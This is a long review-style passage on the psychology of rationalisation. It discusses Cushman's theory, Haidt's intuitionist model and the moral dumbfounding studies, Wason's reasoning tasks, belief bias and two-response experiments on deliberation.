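P(belief | action) is proportional to P(action | belief) × P(belief).

Both beliefs would explain the recoil, but the one about crossbows was absurd to begin with. Suppose the person first thought there was a 25% chance that snakes were dangerous. If she recoils from dangerous animals 90% of the time and from harmless ones 30% of the time, her recoil triples the odds of danger from 1:3 to 1:1, and she should now put the chance at 50%.

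An instinct resembles Yudkowsky's curious inquirer rather than his clever arguer to the extent that it responds to real danger. A student who argues for higher fees because an experimenter asked her to would have done so whether or not higher fees were a good idea, so having agreed should teach her nothing about their merits. Cushman's theory can explain why her view might shift a little anyway, as the result of a generally useful process going wrong in an artificial situation, but the shift is not evidence that the process is useful.

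Habits raise a further problem, because the experience that trained the habit should also have taught the person the relevant facts. Cushman replies that people forget the facts but keep the habit. Someone may avoid a restaurant long after forgetting the meal that put her off. Habits may also contain useful goals that the person has never put into words. A tennis player who always rushes to the net after serving might notice this, conclude that she is trying to win the point while her opponent is off balance, and then plan for it.

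### Three challenges to Cushman's theory

Stafford (2020), in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, argues that there is less to explain than Cushman supposes. In Sharot's holiday experiment, the largest average change was about 0.07 points on a six-point scale, equivalent to one rating in fourteen moving by a whole point while the rest stayed the same. Brehm's effect was about 11% of his scale. Festinger and Carlsmith's was about 13%, with only 20 people in each group. Stafford adds that some of Cushman's most vivid cases are split-brain patients and Jason Bourne, a film character with amnesia who learns who he is by watching what he does.

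Stafford does not deny that rationalisation happens. Small changes in liking can matter when someone is nearly indifferent, since liking the toaster slightly more may lead them to choose it over the radio next time. But these changes rarely turn dislike into liking, so they are weak evidence that people's actions regularly overturn their beliefs.

Stanford, Thomas and Sarnecka (2020), in *Rationalization may improve predictability rather than accuracy*, accept that rationalising is useful but doubt that it works by giving people truer beliefs. They argue that it sometimes improves decisions by making beliefs less accurate, and that its main advantage is to make people more predictable and so more attractive to cooperate with. Suppose a man returns a lost wallet on impulse and concludes that he is the kind of person who always returns things. This may be false, but if he adopts it as a rule,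 others can safely trust him with money. His new belief would influence what he does next, as it would on Cushman's theory, but testing whether it was true would not measure its value.

Other commentators ask when the benefits of rationalising should appear. If rationalising helps people plan, those who do it more should plan better, training people to do it should improve their planning, and preventing it should make their planning worse. Cushman's article offers little evidence of this kind. Cognitive behavioural therapy, which encourages people to examine their thoughts and actions, does help with problem solving, but it also teaches many other skills. People who endlessly go over their past actions are more likely to be depressed and anxious, so spending more time explaining one's actions isn't always better.

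Stephen Weinberg and Jonathan Weinberg, in another reply to Cushman, suggest that it depends on the quality of feedback. A driver who moves from Boston to Brisbane soon learns which habits are wrong. Someone saving for retirement makes few decisions and learns the results decades later. Suppose a young worker saves little because older colleagues do, and then invents a sensible-sounding reason for it. If those colleagues have generous pensions and she doesn't, her reason will keep her from seeing that she copied people in a different position.

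### What remains of the evidence

People adjust their beliefs to fit their actions, but the changes that have survived careful testing are modest. Choosing a thing makes people like it somewhat more, even after allowing for Chen and Risen's objection. Writing in favour of an unpopular policy makes people slightly less opposed to it, though this may be due more to the arguments than to the act of writing them. The dramatic findings have held up less well, because the very large effects came from tiny samples and Martin's followers did not resist the evidence for long.

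The order claim is therefore true of part of what people think about their past choices, and the size of that part depends on how strong their opinions were beforehand. Students who disliked higher fees before writing still disliked them afterwards, so most of their attitude must have come from something other than the essay. Free-choice experiments use goods that people like about equally, which leaves the most room for a choice to change their preferences.

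## Experiments on moral judgements people cannot defend

People condemn things that don't affect them, such as what strangers do in private, and they can't always say why. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, Haidt (2001) began with this difficulty and proposed a general theory of moral judgement, in which people usually reach moral judgements by intuition and produce reasons afterwards, mainly to influence other people.

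He was arguing against the tradition of Lawrence Kohlberg, the American psychologist who most shaped research on morality from the 1960s. Kohlberg told people about a man called Heinz, who must decide whether to break into a shop and steal a drug that may save his dying wife. He graded their answers by how sophisticated their reasons were, and believed that conscious reasoning produced their judgements.

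In 1991, Elliot Turiel and colleagues found in interviews that people who thought life begins at conception generally opposed abortion. The researchers took this belief to be one of the assumptions behind the opposition. Haidt objected that such interviews can't show whether the belief or the judgement came first, since a gut feeling against abortion could just as well have produced the belief.

### The social intuitionist model

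Haidt's model has six links. He thinks the first four account for most moral judgement.

1. Intuitive judgement: someone hears about an act and at once feels approval or disapproval, without noticing any steps that led there.
2. Post hoc reasoning: having judged, the person searches for arguments that support the judgement.
3. Reasoned persuasion: the person puts these arguments to others. Haidt thinks that when they succeed, they do so by triggering new intuitions in the listener and not by logical force.
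4. Social persuasion: people move towards the judgements of friends and allies even if nobody offers an argument.
5. Reasoned judgement: a person works out a verdict by logic and overrides the initial intuition.
6. Private reflection: while thinking a case over, a person has a new intuition that conflicts with the first, often by imagining being in someone else's position.

Haidt thinks private reasoning can shape a judgement in only two ways, which he calls reasoned judgement and private reflection. In reasoned judgement, people override an intuition by logic. He expects this to be rare and to happen mainly when the intuition is weak and they have attention to spare. If the intuition is strong, he thinks people usually still have it even when they express a different opinion. Reasoning has slightly more influence in private reflection, where a person with two conflicting intuitions may consciously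 apply a rule to choose between them, or may just follow the stronger one.

In his view, moral reasoning can be objective only when people have time, spare attention and a wish to be accurate, and have no earlier judgement to defend and no relationship or cherished belief at stake. He thinks real disputes seldom meet these conditions. He makes a partial exception for philosophers, although experiments have found that the order in which philosophers read dilemmas can affect their verdicts too.

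He therefore claims that moral reasoning is "rarely the direct cause" of moral judgement. He accepts the order and cause claims for most moral judgements but not a general insensitivity claim, because he thinks people's intuitions change when friends disagree with them or someone gets them to see a case differently. For example, he thinks Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech changed minds more through images than through logic.

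Haidt and Kohlberg's followers disagree partly about what to call reasoning. Suppose a man condemns a friend for missing a funeral, then imagines himself in her place, remembers how ill she has been and relents. Haidt would say that he had a new intuition, while Kohlberg's followers would say that he thought of a reason and it changed his mind. Both descriptions fit, and on either one he changed his judgement in response to a fact about his friend.

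### Haidt's four reasons

Haidt gave four reasons for thinking that private reasoning does little, the first being that intuition is fast. People who watch five seconds of a stranger's behaviour form almost the same impression as people who watch for much longer, and pleasant or unpleasant words and faces affect people's responses within a quarter of a second. These findings show that intuition acts early, but not what reasoning does later.

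He also argued that people reason like a lawyer defending a client rather than a judge seeking the truth. In a 1996 experiment, people were told the opinion of a partner they expected to discuss an issue with, and they shifted their own opinion towards it before the discussion began. But according to the 2015 review *Moral judgment as information processing*, most evidence of biased reasoning concerns what people want to believe about themselves, such as that they are clever or healthy. People judging a stranger have no such stake in the verdict. The review still concludes that moral judgements can bias later reasoning.

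Haidt's third argument was that people readily invent explanations for what they do. His evidence included Nisbett and Wilson's work, studies of split-brain patients, and a 1966 experiment in which some participants took a dummy pill that they were told caused palpitations and other symptoms of electric shock. They tolerated four times as much shock as the others, apparently because they blamed the pill for their symptoms. Only a quarter of them said they had blamed the pill, and one suggested that building radios as a teenager had got him used to shocks.

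Young children often say that an act is wrong because the person who did it will get punished. But Turiel found that they also think hitting someone is wrong when nobody punishes it, so this reason can't be what their judgement depends on. They could still have a better reason that they find harder to put into words.

The last argument concerns behaviour. Scores on tests of moral reasoning predict good behaviour only weakly once researchers allow for intelligence, and psychopaths can understand exactly how they harm people and not care. These findings support Hume's point that reason alone doesn't motivate people, but they are weak evidence about how people reach a verdict. One of Haidt's examples is evidence against him on that question. Patients with damage to a region at the front of the brain lose most of their emotional responses and make disastrous decisions in their own lives, yet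 they give normal answers to hypothetical moral dilemmas.

Much of this evidence came from outside morality, and Haidt presented the model as a plausible alternative, not an established fact. A set of interviews seemed to connect it most directly to moral judgement.

### The Julie and Mark interviews

For *Moral dumbfounding* (2000), Björklund, Haidt and Murphy interviewed about 30 students at the University of Virginia. In the best-known story, Julie and Mark, adult siblings, are on holiday together and decide to have sex. They use two forms of contraception. They enjoy it but decide not to do it again, and they keep it a secret, which makes them feel closer. The interviewer asked whether what they did was OK and then acted as devil's advocate. If a student mentioned birth defects, the interviewer pointed to the contraception. If a student said the siblings would suffer emotionally, the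 interviewer replied that in the story they didn't.

At first, 20% of the students said that what Julie and Mark did was OK, and by the end 32% did. Many of the others ran out of reasons and said something like "I don't know, I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong." Björklund and colleagues called this state moral dumbfounding, which means keeping a moral judgement while admitting to having no reason for it. Students also discussed a laboratory worker who cooks and eats flesh from a donated body, and Heinz, whose case let them argue about harm and rights. They made far fewer unsupported declarations, such as "it's just wrong", about Heinz than about Julie and Mark.

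The interviews became one of the most cited pieces of evidence in moral psychology, but they are weak evidence. McHugh explains in his doctoral thesis, *Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement*, that the study was never peer reviewed and that Björklund and colleagues did not report how many students they classed as dumbfounded. The 68% who still objected at the end can't be taken as that number, because they include any student who still had a reason.

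Haidt and Björklund later described a second study, in which half the participants had to do an attention task during the interview. These participants were dumbfounded more often than the others but made the same judgements. We should expect this if people judge by intuition and use reasoning to defend their judgements. Haidt and Björklund have published few details of the study. McHugh and colleagues found in 2023 that a mental burden can make people less likely to give reasons, but they could not tell whether this happened with the Julie and Mark story.

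If Haidt interpreted the interviews correctly, they support the insensitivity claim as well as the order and cause claims, because the students kept their judgements after the interviewer rebutted each reason they gave. But this follows only if the interviewer's rebuttals removed the reasons the students relied on.

### Whether participants believed the story

In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) doubted that the interviewer had done so. They imagine Cassie, who eats only tuna caught without harming dolphins. A colleague gives her a can without the usual dolphin-safe label and assures her that he has checked the brand, but she still refuses it. She is unreasonable only if she trusts his research and has no other objection, such as a rule against accepting gifts from colleagues.

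In their first study, 24 students read the story and rated how believable its claims were, from 0 to 100. They readily believed that the siblings would keep the secret (83), but doubted that the siblings' relationship would be unharmed (25) and that there would be no bad consequences for the siblings or those close to them (20).

Royzman and colleagues then repeated the interview with 28 other students, 21 of whom thought what the siblings did was wrong. These students could choose reasons from a list and add their own. After the interviewer went through the story's safeguards and declared that no harm had occurred or would occur, the average number of listed reasons they chose fell from 2.0 to 0.3. Fifteen of the 21 chose the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong, most of them after hearing the counterargument.

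By Haidt's criteria these students were dumbfounded, but the interview had changed what they were willing to say much more than what they believed. Afterwards, all 21 said they could not believe that the act would have no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the conflict with their earlier answers, most said they had felt pressed to drop the subject of harm, or had assumed they had to answer as if there had been none. Some had also withdrawn the objection that incest is wrong in itself, although the interviewer's assurance about harm did not address it.

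In the final study, 53 students answered questions weeks apart, so that they were less likely to make one answer fit another. They first judged Julie and Mark. Four weeks later they said whether they could believe the act was harmless, and whether breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong in itself or only if it harms someone. Only 14 students both accepted that the siblings had done no harm and thought that a harmless breach was acceptable, which left them without either reason to object.

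Four of the 14 had said that what the siblings did was not OK. The researchers interviewed them and pointed out the inconsistency. One withdrew her judgement, another decided that breaking a norm is wrong in itself, and a third said he had only been reporting what society thinks. That left one student out of 53 who kept the judgement without a reason.

Only 4 of the 14 students without a reason (29%) condemned the siblings, compared with 32 of the other 39 (82%). In the same study, doubting that the relationship would survive unharmed predicted disapproval better than disgust did. People's verdicts therefore matched their beliefs about harm and norms quite closely.

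This doesn't settle whether the disapproval or the expectation of harm came first, for the same reason that Turiel's abortion findings didn't. Kurt Gray and colleagues have found that people quickly and automatically infer harm when they think an act is wrong. A student who recoiled from the story may therefore have concluded that the siblings were bound to suffer. Royzman and colleagues accept that this may have happened, but reply that students who sincerely expect harm do have a reason. That is a good answer to the claim that the students had no reasons, but if disapproval made them expect harm, they were still rationalising, even though they were not dumbfounded.

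### Whether endorsing a reason means judging by it

Cillian McHugh and his colleagues have defended the view that dumbfounding is real. In *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (2017), they repeated the interviews with four stories and found that 17% of responses were admissions of having no reason and 9% were unsupported declarations. When people answered on a computer, without an interviewer, 16% to 20% admitted having no reason. These rates are far lower than 68%, but dumbfounding persisted when the social pressure was reduced.

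In *Reasons or rationalizations* (2020), McHugh, McGann and colleagues then argued that Royzman and colleagues had wrongly excluded many people from the count. They give the example of Pat, who doesn't want to go swimming because changing and drying off is too much effort. When his friend John remarks that a surfing competition will make the place crowded, Pat says, "Yeah exactly!" Pat endorses the reason, but it had nothing to do with his decision. Similarly, someone may agree that Julie and Mark's relationship could suffer without having condemned them for that reason.

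So McHugh and colleagues set a stricter standard. They asked people to explain their judgement of the story in their own words, and counted a principle as someone's reason only if that person mentioned it in the explanation and endorsed it in a separate question. In two of the three studies, they also checked whether people applied the idea of harm consistently, by asking them about boxing, contact sports and risky activities in general.

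To test for dumbfounding, the researchers presented several counterarguments, then had participants read that the siblings had harmed nobody and choose between "There is nothing wrong", "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason" and "It's wrong and I can provide a valid reason". The third and largest study had 502 participants, 88 of whom said they couldn't think of a reason. The number of these who count as dumbfounded depends on whom the researchers exclude.

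| People excluded because they had a reason | People remaining | Remaining people who said "can't think of a reason" | As a share of all 502 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those who endorsed harm or the norm (Royzman and colleagues' rule) | 84 | 9 | 2% |
| Those who both mentioned and endorsed one of them | 294 | 52 | 10% |
| The same, but harm counts only if applied consistently | 345 | 69 | 14% |

One result clearly supports McHugh and colleagues. Of the 125 people who said Julie and Mark did nothing wrong, 66 had endorsed one of the two supposed reasons for condemning what they did, so agreeing with a reason is not enough to make people judge by it.

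But the stricter standard also has problems. Someone may think that harm makes incest wrong and still approve of boxing, because boxers train for the risk and the sport has other benefits. Counting harm as her reason only if she also condemns boxing treats one consideration as an absolute rule. Requiring people to state their reason in their own words also assumes that they can state what drives their judgements, which Haidt denies. A person who judged by the risk to the siblings' relationship but wrote "it's disgusting" would still be counted as unable to defend the judgement.

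McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, ran the test in China, India, and the Middle East and North Africa, and found dumbfounding in all three samples. The story about eating human flesh produced the most in the Chinese sample, while the dilemma about pushing one person to his death to save five others produced the most in the other two. The result for the dilemma is surprising, because the person's death is an obvious reason to object. People who say they can't think of a reason after a series of counterarguments may mean that they can't think of one that would satisfy the questioner.

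The lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding* also defend the original study. Björklund and colleagues predicted more dumbfounding over offensive but harmless acts than over a case like Heinz's, and the notes point out that Royzman and colleagues never tested that comparison and did find one dumbfounded student. These are fair objections to the conclusion that dumbfounding doesn't exist. But the view that reason is mainly after-the-fact rationalisation requires much more than the existence of dumbfounding, and even in McHugh and colleagues' largest study only about one person in six admitted to having no reason.

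### What happens when people think about possible harm

A person can believe everything in the story and still have a reason to object. Drunk drivers who get home safely have harmed nobody, but most people still condemn them for the risk they took. Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, suggest that many people judge Julie and Mark in the same way. The siblings didn't know that all would go well, so an interviewer who replies that no harm occurred has not answered the objection.

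In an experiment with 636 people, Stanley and colleagues used the story about eating human flesh and a milder version of the Julie and Mark story, in which the two are first cousins. Half the participants then read about three things that could have gone wrong, such as the contraception failing or the family finding out. The others read about three harmless differences, such as a trip to Switzerland instead of France. Everyone rated how wrong the act was on a scale from 1 to 7.

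The reminder of possible harm raised the average rating from 4.57 to 5.04 for the cousins and from 6.11 to 6.46 for the laboratory worker. The researchers assigned people to the two lists at random, so the differences show that a reason changed the judgements, which is evidence against the insensitivity claim. Unlike the correlations in Royzman and colleagues' study, these differences can't result from people inferring harm from wrongness.

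The effect was small, however (*d* = 0.23 and 0.29). Most people had presumably thought of some of the risks already, so a reminder couldn't add much. But most of the condemnation may also have had another source. In a separate study by Stanley and colleagues, ratings of wrongness correlated more strongly with disgust (0.80 for the cousins) than with perceived risk (0.61). Haidt could add that picturing an angry family triggers a new intuition, as his model predicts successful arguments do. The experiment can't rule that out, since both accounts predict harsher ratings.

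### Whether people switch sides in a dilemma

Stories about taboos are unusual because most people have never had to argue about them. In *Reasons Probably Won't Change Your Mind* (2018), Matthew Stanley and colleagues instead studied dilemmas with two defensible options. Participants chose an option, read reasons for and against it, and could then choose again. The researchers reported that participants rarely switched, rated new reasons in a way that favoured their first choice, and ended up more confident in it.

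The low rate of switching is weaker evidence than it looks, because reasons can considerably change how sure people are without changing their choice. Suppose someone is 80% sure that Heinz should steal the drug, which means odds of 4 to 1. If the reasons against stealing halve those odds, she should now be about 67% sure, and she will still make the same choice. She would switch only if the reasons cut her odds by more than a factor of four.

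The increase in confidence is more revealing, because reasons of equal strength on both sides should leave people about as sure as they were. It suggests that participants gave too much credit to the reasons on their own side. But it does not fit the cause claim neatly, because if reading the reasons made people surer, the reasons contributed to the strength of the final judgement, even if they had no part in the original choice.

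Stanley and colleagues also cite evidence on the other side. In a 2009 study by Tania Lombrozo, the moral principles that people accepted predicted their judgements across a range of dilemmas. In 2015 Zachary Horne and colleagues found that reminding people of a principle they accepted made many of them change a moral judgement. We would not expect either result if principles had no effect on judgements. Other researchers have tested whether arguments also change what people do, such as whether they eat meat.

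### Giving people time to reflect

Haidt's model allows for reasoned judgement but predicts that it will be rare. In *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2012), Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene tried to produce it in the laboratory. In their first experiment, some participants did puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer before they read moral dilemmas, and others did them afterwards. Those who did the puzzles first were more willing to approve of harming one person to save several. Paxton and colleagues thought the puzzles had made people more reflective.

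The second experiment used the story of Julie and Mark again. Half the participants read a strong argument in the siblings' defence, and the other half read a weak one. The strong argument was that humans evolved to find incest disgusting because it can lead to birth defects, so the disgust is no reason to condemn a couple who have used contraception. The weak argument was that sex between them would increase the amount of love in the world. Some participants could answer immediately, while others had to wait two minutes.

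People who had to wait were more accepting of the siblings after the strong argument than after the weak one. For those who could answer at once, the strength of the argument made little difference. This design tests whether people respond to the quality of reasons. If people use reasons only to justify judgements they have already made, a good argument should work no better than a silly one, however long they think.

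If it had replicated, this finding would be the best evidence in the field that private reasoning can overcome a strong moral intuition. In 2022 Jan Herec and colleagues published preregistered replications of both experiments and did not reproduce the effects of reflection. Reflection may still change moral judgements, since two minutes may be too short to overturn a lifelong aversion, but the original experiments are now weak evidence against Haidt.

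### Whether intuitions embody earlier reasoning

Several philosophers accept that moral judgements are mostly quick and automatic but deny that this makes reason unimportant. In *Is the Emotional Dog Wagging Its Rational Tail, or Chasing It?* (2006), Cordelia Fine argues that an automatic judgement may result from earlier reasoning that has become habitual, and that people can catch an automatic reaction and correct it, as when someone notices a prejudiced thought and rejects it.

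A woman might give up meat at twenty because several books about farming convinced her that eating it is wrong. At forty, she is disgusted by the smell of bacon and instantly condemns eating it, but she has forgotten most of the arguments, so an interviewer could easily leave her dumbfounded. The order claim is true of her judgement today, because it comes to mind before any reason. But the cause claim is false of her moral view as a whole, because her reading produced the intuition. An experimenter who met her only at forty would see the intuition but not the reading behind it.

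*Just wrong?* describes how such a change could happen. A person deliberately applies a rule to one case after another, and each application makes the next case easier to classify, until the person reaches the verdict without effort. Drivers learn to brake in much the same way.

Jeanette Kennett and Fine (2009), in *Will the Real Moral Judgment Please Stand Up?*, go further, arguing that a reaction is a genuine moral judgement only if the person can reflect on it and endorse or reject it. On their account, reason matters because people can supervise their intuitions, even if they seldom do. Haidt could accept much of this, since he allows private reflection. His claim was about how often reasoning produces judgements, so a capacity that people rarely use would not refute it.

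Joshua May, in *Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* (2018), doubts that the reasoning behind a moral judgement has to be in the past or conscious. He argues that moral judgements generally result from inference, much of it unconscious, for instance about what someone intended and what harm followed, so people may have reasons they can't state. A 2006 study by Fiery Cushman, Liane Young and Marc Hauser supports part of this. People's judgements tended to follow the principle that harm done as a means to an end is worse than harm that is only a side effect, but many people could not state that principle when asked to justify their answers.

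If May is right, moral judgements are sensitive to evidence, like the judgement of the nurse who was alarmed by her patient's breathing. But his case depends partly on counting steps that nobody is aware of as "reasoning", whereas Haidt defines reasoning as a conscious process. They could agree that a woman unconsciously took account of an agent's intention and that she made up the explanation she gave afterwards. May's argument shows that a judgement can be reasonable even if the person explains it badly.

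Anyone who appeals to earlier reasoning has to show case by case that it took place, and incest is an unpromising case. McHugh and colleagues suggest in *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* that people learn such taboos by seeing others express disgust and change the subject. They become very sure that the act is wrong because everyone treats it as wrong, and they have no practice in saying why. Jones's Baptist acquired his faith in a similar way, but he also picked up arguments for it.

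However, the reasoning need not be the individual's own. A taboo may last because it protects people, as the Fijian taboo on toxic fish does, even if nobody who follows it can explain how. In *The causal cognition of wrong doing* (2015), the anthropologists Astuti and Bloch report something similar from Madagascar, where each had done years of fieldwork. People there say that incest ruins crops, overturns canoes and kills children, even if the couple didn't know they were related. When asked why incest has these effects, people gave many answers, none of which seemed sufficient even to those who gave them.

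Astuti and Bloch think that their informants had a reason but struggled to state it because it was so large. People in these villages rely on kinship to know who they are and how to treat one another, so allowing incest would call every other rule into question. Astuti and Bloch suggest that American students may have been dumbfounded for a similar reason. This is an interpretation, not an experimental result, and a defender of Haidt could call it a rationalisation that the anthropologists supplied for their informants. To test it, researchers could check whether people who care more about family roles condemn Julie and Mark more severely, even when they feel no more disgust than others.

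## Reasoning problems answered before and after deliberation

People disagree about whether Julie and Mark did anything wrong, so researchers can't tell whether students who think about the story for longer reach a better verdict. Problems in logic and probability have known correct answers, so researchers can use them to check whether extra thought improves people's answers or only supplies reasons for the answers they already had.

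### Wason's four cards

The British psychologist Peter Wason introduced the best-known problem of this kind, the selection task, in 1966. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The sides facing up show A, D, 3 and 7. The experimenter claims that if any of these cards has an A on one side, it has a 3 on the other. Which cards do you need to turn over to find out whether the claim is true?

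Only a card that pairs an A with a number other than 3 would make the claim false.

- The A could have another number on its back, so you need to turn it over.
- The D doesn't matter, because the claim is only about cards with an A.
- The 3 doesn't matter either. An A on its back would fit the claim, and any other letter would have no bearing on it.
- The 7 could have an A on its back, so you need to turn it over.

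The answer is A and 7. According to Over and Evans, in *Human Reasoning* (2024), only about 10% of participants choose it, and most of them are university students. The usual choices are A alone, or A and 3.

Wason thought people were trying to prove the claim true, so they looked for an A paired with a 3. Jonathan Evans, his former doctoral student, suspected they were simply picking the cards the claim mentioned. In 1973 Evans and a colleague tested this by adding a "not", so that the claim became "If there is an A on one side, there is not a 3 on the other." People who wanted to confirm the new claim should have chosen the A and the 7. They still chose the A and the 3, which was now the right answer, because an A paired with a 3 would refute the claim. Wason accepted that his explanation had been wrong.

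### Justifications that followed the cards

Evans's result puzzled Wason, because people who explained their choices in an earlier experiment had seemed to understand the logic. In 1975 he and Evans gave the same people both versions of the task and asked them to write why they chose or rejected each card. Both times, most people chose the two cards named in the claim. They generally wrote that they were trying to prove the claim false when it contained "not" and true when it didn't.

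People who began with the "not" version lost their apparent insight when they moved on to the ordinary one. If they had really chosen their cards to refute the claim, they could have done so again. Wason and Evans concluded that an unconscious process had led people to the cards and that a separate, conscious process had then produced the reasons. Lucas and Ball replicated the findings in all essential details in 2005.

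This is good evidence for the cause claim because, as in the stocking experiment, the researchers found an influence that participants didn't report. It is weaker evidence for the order claim because nobody recorded whether the reasons came to mind before or after people settled on the cards.

In 1976, Evans and Wason told different groups that different sets of cards were the solution, although only one set was correct, and asked people to explain why. People found a reason for whichever set they were given and were usually confident in it. It is reasonable to work out why a given answer is right, as a student might after looking it up at the back of a textbook. But the students in this experiment also found convincing reasons for wrong answers, so how easily they found a reason was no guide to whether the answer was right.

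People working alone on an abstract puzzle may not show reasoning at its best, and groups that discuss the selection task do much better.

### The 2-4-6 task and positive testing

Wason's earlier puzzle, from 1960, seemed to show people protecting a belief. He told participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three numbers. He told them whether each set followed the rule. Many people guessed that the numbers had to go up by two, tried sets such as 5, 7, 9, and always heard "yes". The rule was any three numbers in ascending order. Someone who tried 1, 5, 6 would also have heard "yes" and learned that the guess was wrong.

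Wason concluded that people look for confirmation when they should be trying to refute their ideas. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha replied in 1987 that people often do well to test cases in which they expect a "yes", which they called the positive test strategy. A positive test can refute a guess. If Wason's rule had been "three even numbers", anyone who tried 5, 7, 9 would have heard "no". The strategy failed in his puzzle because every set that fitted the guess also fitted his more general rule.

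Positive tests are often more likely than negative ones to expose a mistake. Suppose that 10 people in a town of 1,000 have food poisoning, and a doctor suspects that the victims are exactly the 10 people who ate at a certain café. In fact, only 6 of the victims ate there. If the doctor tests one of the café's customers, there is a 4 in 10 chance of finding a healthy person, which would refute the theory. If the doctor instead tests someone who didn't eat there, the chance of finding a victim, which would also refute it, is only 4 in 990.

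Positive testing is poor evidence that people are defending a belief. Wason's participants had no stake in the rule, and a single "no" would have shown them that they were wrong. People did much better in later experiments that asked them to look for two rules at once, one for the sets that fitted and one for those that didn't, even though they still mostly used positive tests. Wason's participants seem to have lacked alternative ideas, rather than being unwilling to give up their first one.

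### Arguments with believable and unbelievable conclusions

People do have beliefs to protect when an argument is about familiar things. A valid argument is one whose conclusion must be true if its premises are. Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard tested in 1983 whether people could judge validity without being swayed by what they already thought. One of their valid arguments had a conclusion that most people doubt:

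- No nutritional things are inexpensive.
- Some vitamin tablets are inexpensive.
- Therefore, some vitamin tablets are not nutritional.

The conclusion follows, because the inexpensive tablets can't be nutritional if nothing inexpensive is. One of their invalid arguments had a conclusion that most people accept:

- Nothing addictive is inexpensive.
- Some cigarettes are inexpensive.
- Therefore, some addictive things are not cigarettes.

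These premises imply that some cigarettes are not addictive. But cigarettes could still be the only addictive things, so the conclusion doesn't follow. Even so, 71% of participants judged this argument valid, while only 56% accepted the one about vitamin tablets.

| Share who accepted the argument as valid | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
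| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

This pull towards believable conclusions is called belief bias. But people also accepted valid arguments more often than invalid ones, whether or not they believed the conclusion, and the same individuals sometimes went by logic and sometimes by belief. The claim that people are insensitive to logic is therefore false of their judgements as a whole.

People accepted valid arguments more often than invalid ones, by 18 percentage points when they believed the conclusion and by 46 points when they didn't. Evans and his colleagues suggested that people examine an argument more carefully if they dislike its conclusion. If so, belief determines when people reason, but the reasoning can still affect their verdict. Chad Dube, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit disputed this explanation in 2010, arguing that believing a conclusion mainly makes people readier to call the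 argument valid and does not change how well they tell valid arguments from invalid ones.

Thinking time and ability also affect how much people rely on their beliefs. In a 2005 experiment, people who had only two seconds to answer relied more on belief and less on logic. In a 2010 study of arguments containing "if", participants with higher intelligence scores were better at setting their beliefs aside when told to assume that the premises were true. When asked only how far they believed the conclusion, both higher and lower scorers took their beliefs into account.

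### Two views of what deliberation does

Many psychologists explain such results with dual-process theory, which distinguishes two types of thinking. Type 1 thinking is fast and automatic, and people don't see the steps that lead to its answers. Type 2 thinking is slower and depends on working memory, the small store in which people hold information while they use it. Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) popularised the names System 1 and System 2 for these types.

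Dual-process theory allows that fast answers can be right and slow ones wrong. A chess master can see a good move at once, and a careful thinker may work from false information. In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013) complain that critics often attack a simplified version of the theory that no particular author has proposed.

Dual-process theorists have disagreed about what deliberation does with an intuitive answer. Wason and Evans first proposed that it supplies a justification for the answer. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who think that reasoning evolved for arguing with other people, still prefer this view. On the view that later became standard, deliberation can correct the intuition, but people often don't deliberate because it is hard work. Evans has since tried to combine the two views. He suggests that people always examine their intuitions to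 some extent, which often produces only a rationalisation but sometimes leads them to a different answer.

The views make different predictions about someone who answers a question twice, once on impulse and once after thinking. If deliberation mostly corrects first answers, people who end up with the right answer should have started with the wrong one. If it only justifies them, the second answer should be the same as the first.

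### What happens when people answer twice

Valerie Thompson and colleagues developed this two-response design in 2011, but their participants might have deliberated before giving the first answer. Bago and De Neys made that much harder in *Fast logic?* (2017). In one of their four experiments, people had three seconds to give the first answer, about as long as others had needed just to read the problem and click on something. In another, they had to remember a pattern of four dots in a grid while they answered, which took up working memory. Another combined the time limit with the dots, and the remaining one only told people to answer as quickly as possible. Everyone then saw the problem again and could take as long as they liked to answer.

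Some of the problems were short arguments like those about cigarettes and vitamin tablets. Others set a stereotype against a proportion. Suppose that 995 of the people at an event are IT technicians and 5 are boxers, and you learn that one person picked at random is strong. Many people guess that the person is a boxer. But even if every boxer is strong, the person is more likely to be a technician as long as more than about 1 in 200 technicians are strong.

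Bago and De Neys looked at problems on which the tempting answer was wrong, and compared each person's first and final answers.

| First answer → final answer | Stereotype problems | Arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong → wrong | 56.7% | 48.1% |
| Right → right | 30.0% | 42.3% |
| Wrong → right | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Right → wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% |

People kept their first answer about nine times in ten, whether it was right or wrong. When the final answer was right, the first had already been right in 75% of cases for the stereotype problems and 88% for the arguments, so most right answers were not corrections. Guessing doesn't explain them either, because people did better on the easy problems, where the tempting answer was correct. On those, the first and final answers were both right in 90% of the stereotype problems and 73% of the arguments.

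Deliberation helped a little. With time to think, people changed about 15% of their wrong answers to the stereotype problems and about 10% of their right ones. For the arguments, the figures were 11% and 8%. Some of these changes were probably random, so the best measure of the benefit is the overall rise in accuracy, which was about 7 percentage points for the stereotype problems and 2 for the arguments.

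Another approach is to prevent some people from deliberating and compare their accuracy with that of people who can. A large 2020 study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll, cited in De Neys's *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (2023), did this with a wide range of classic bias problems. Accuracy was 62% with deliberation and 52% without it, so most of the right answers did not depend on unhurried thought.

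These results count against the view that people reason well mainly by correcting their intuitions. They fit the justification view better, but don't establish it. Someone who keeps an answer may have invented an excuse for it, checked it and found nothing wrong, or not thought about it again. The two-response design records answers but not reasons, so it can test the order claim but provides little evidence about the cause claim. Even a small amount of correction contradicts the view that deliberation never changes a judgement.

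### How people know when to think again

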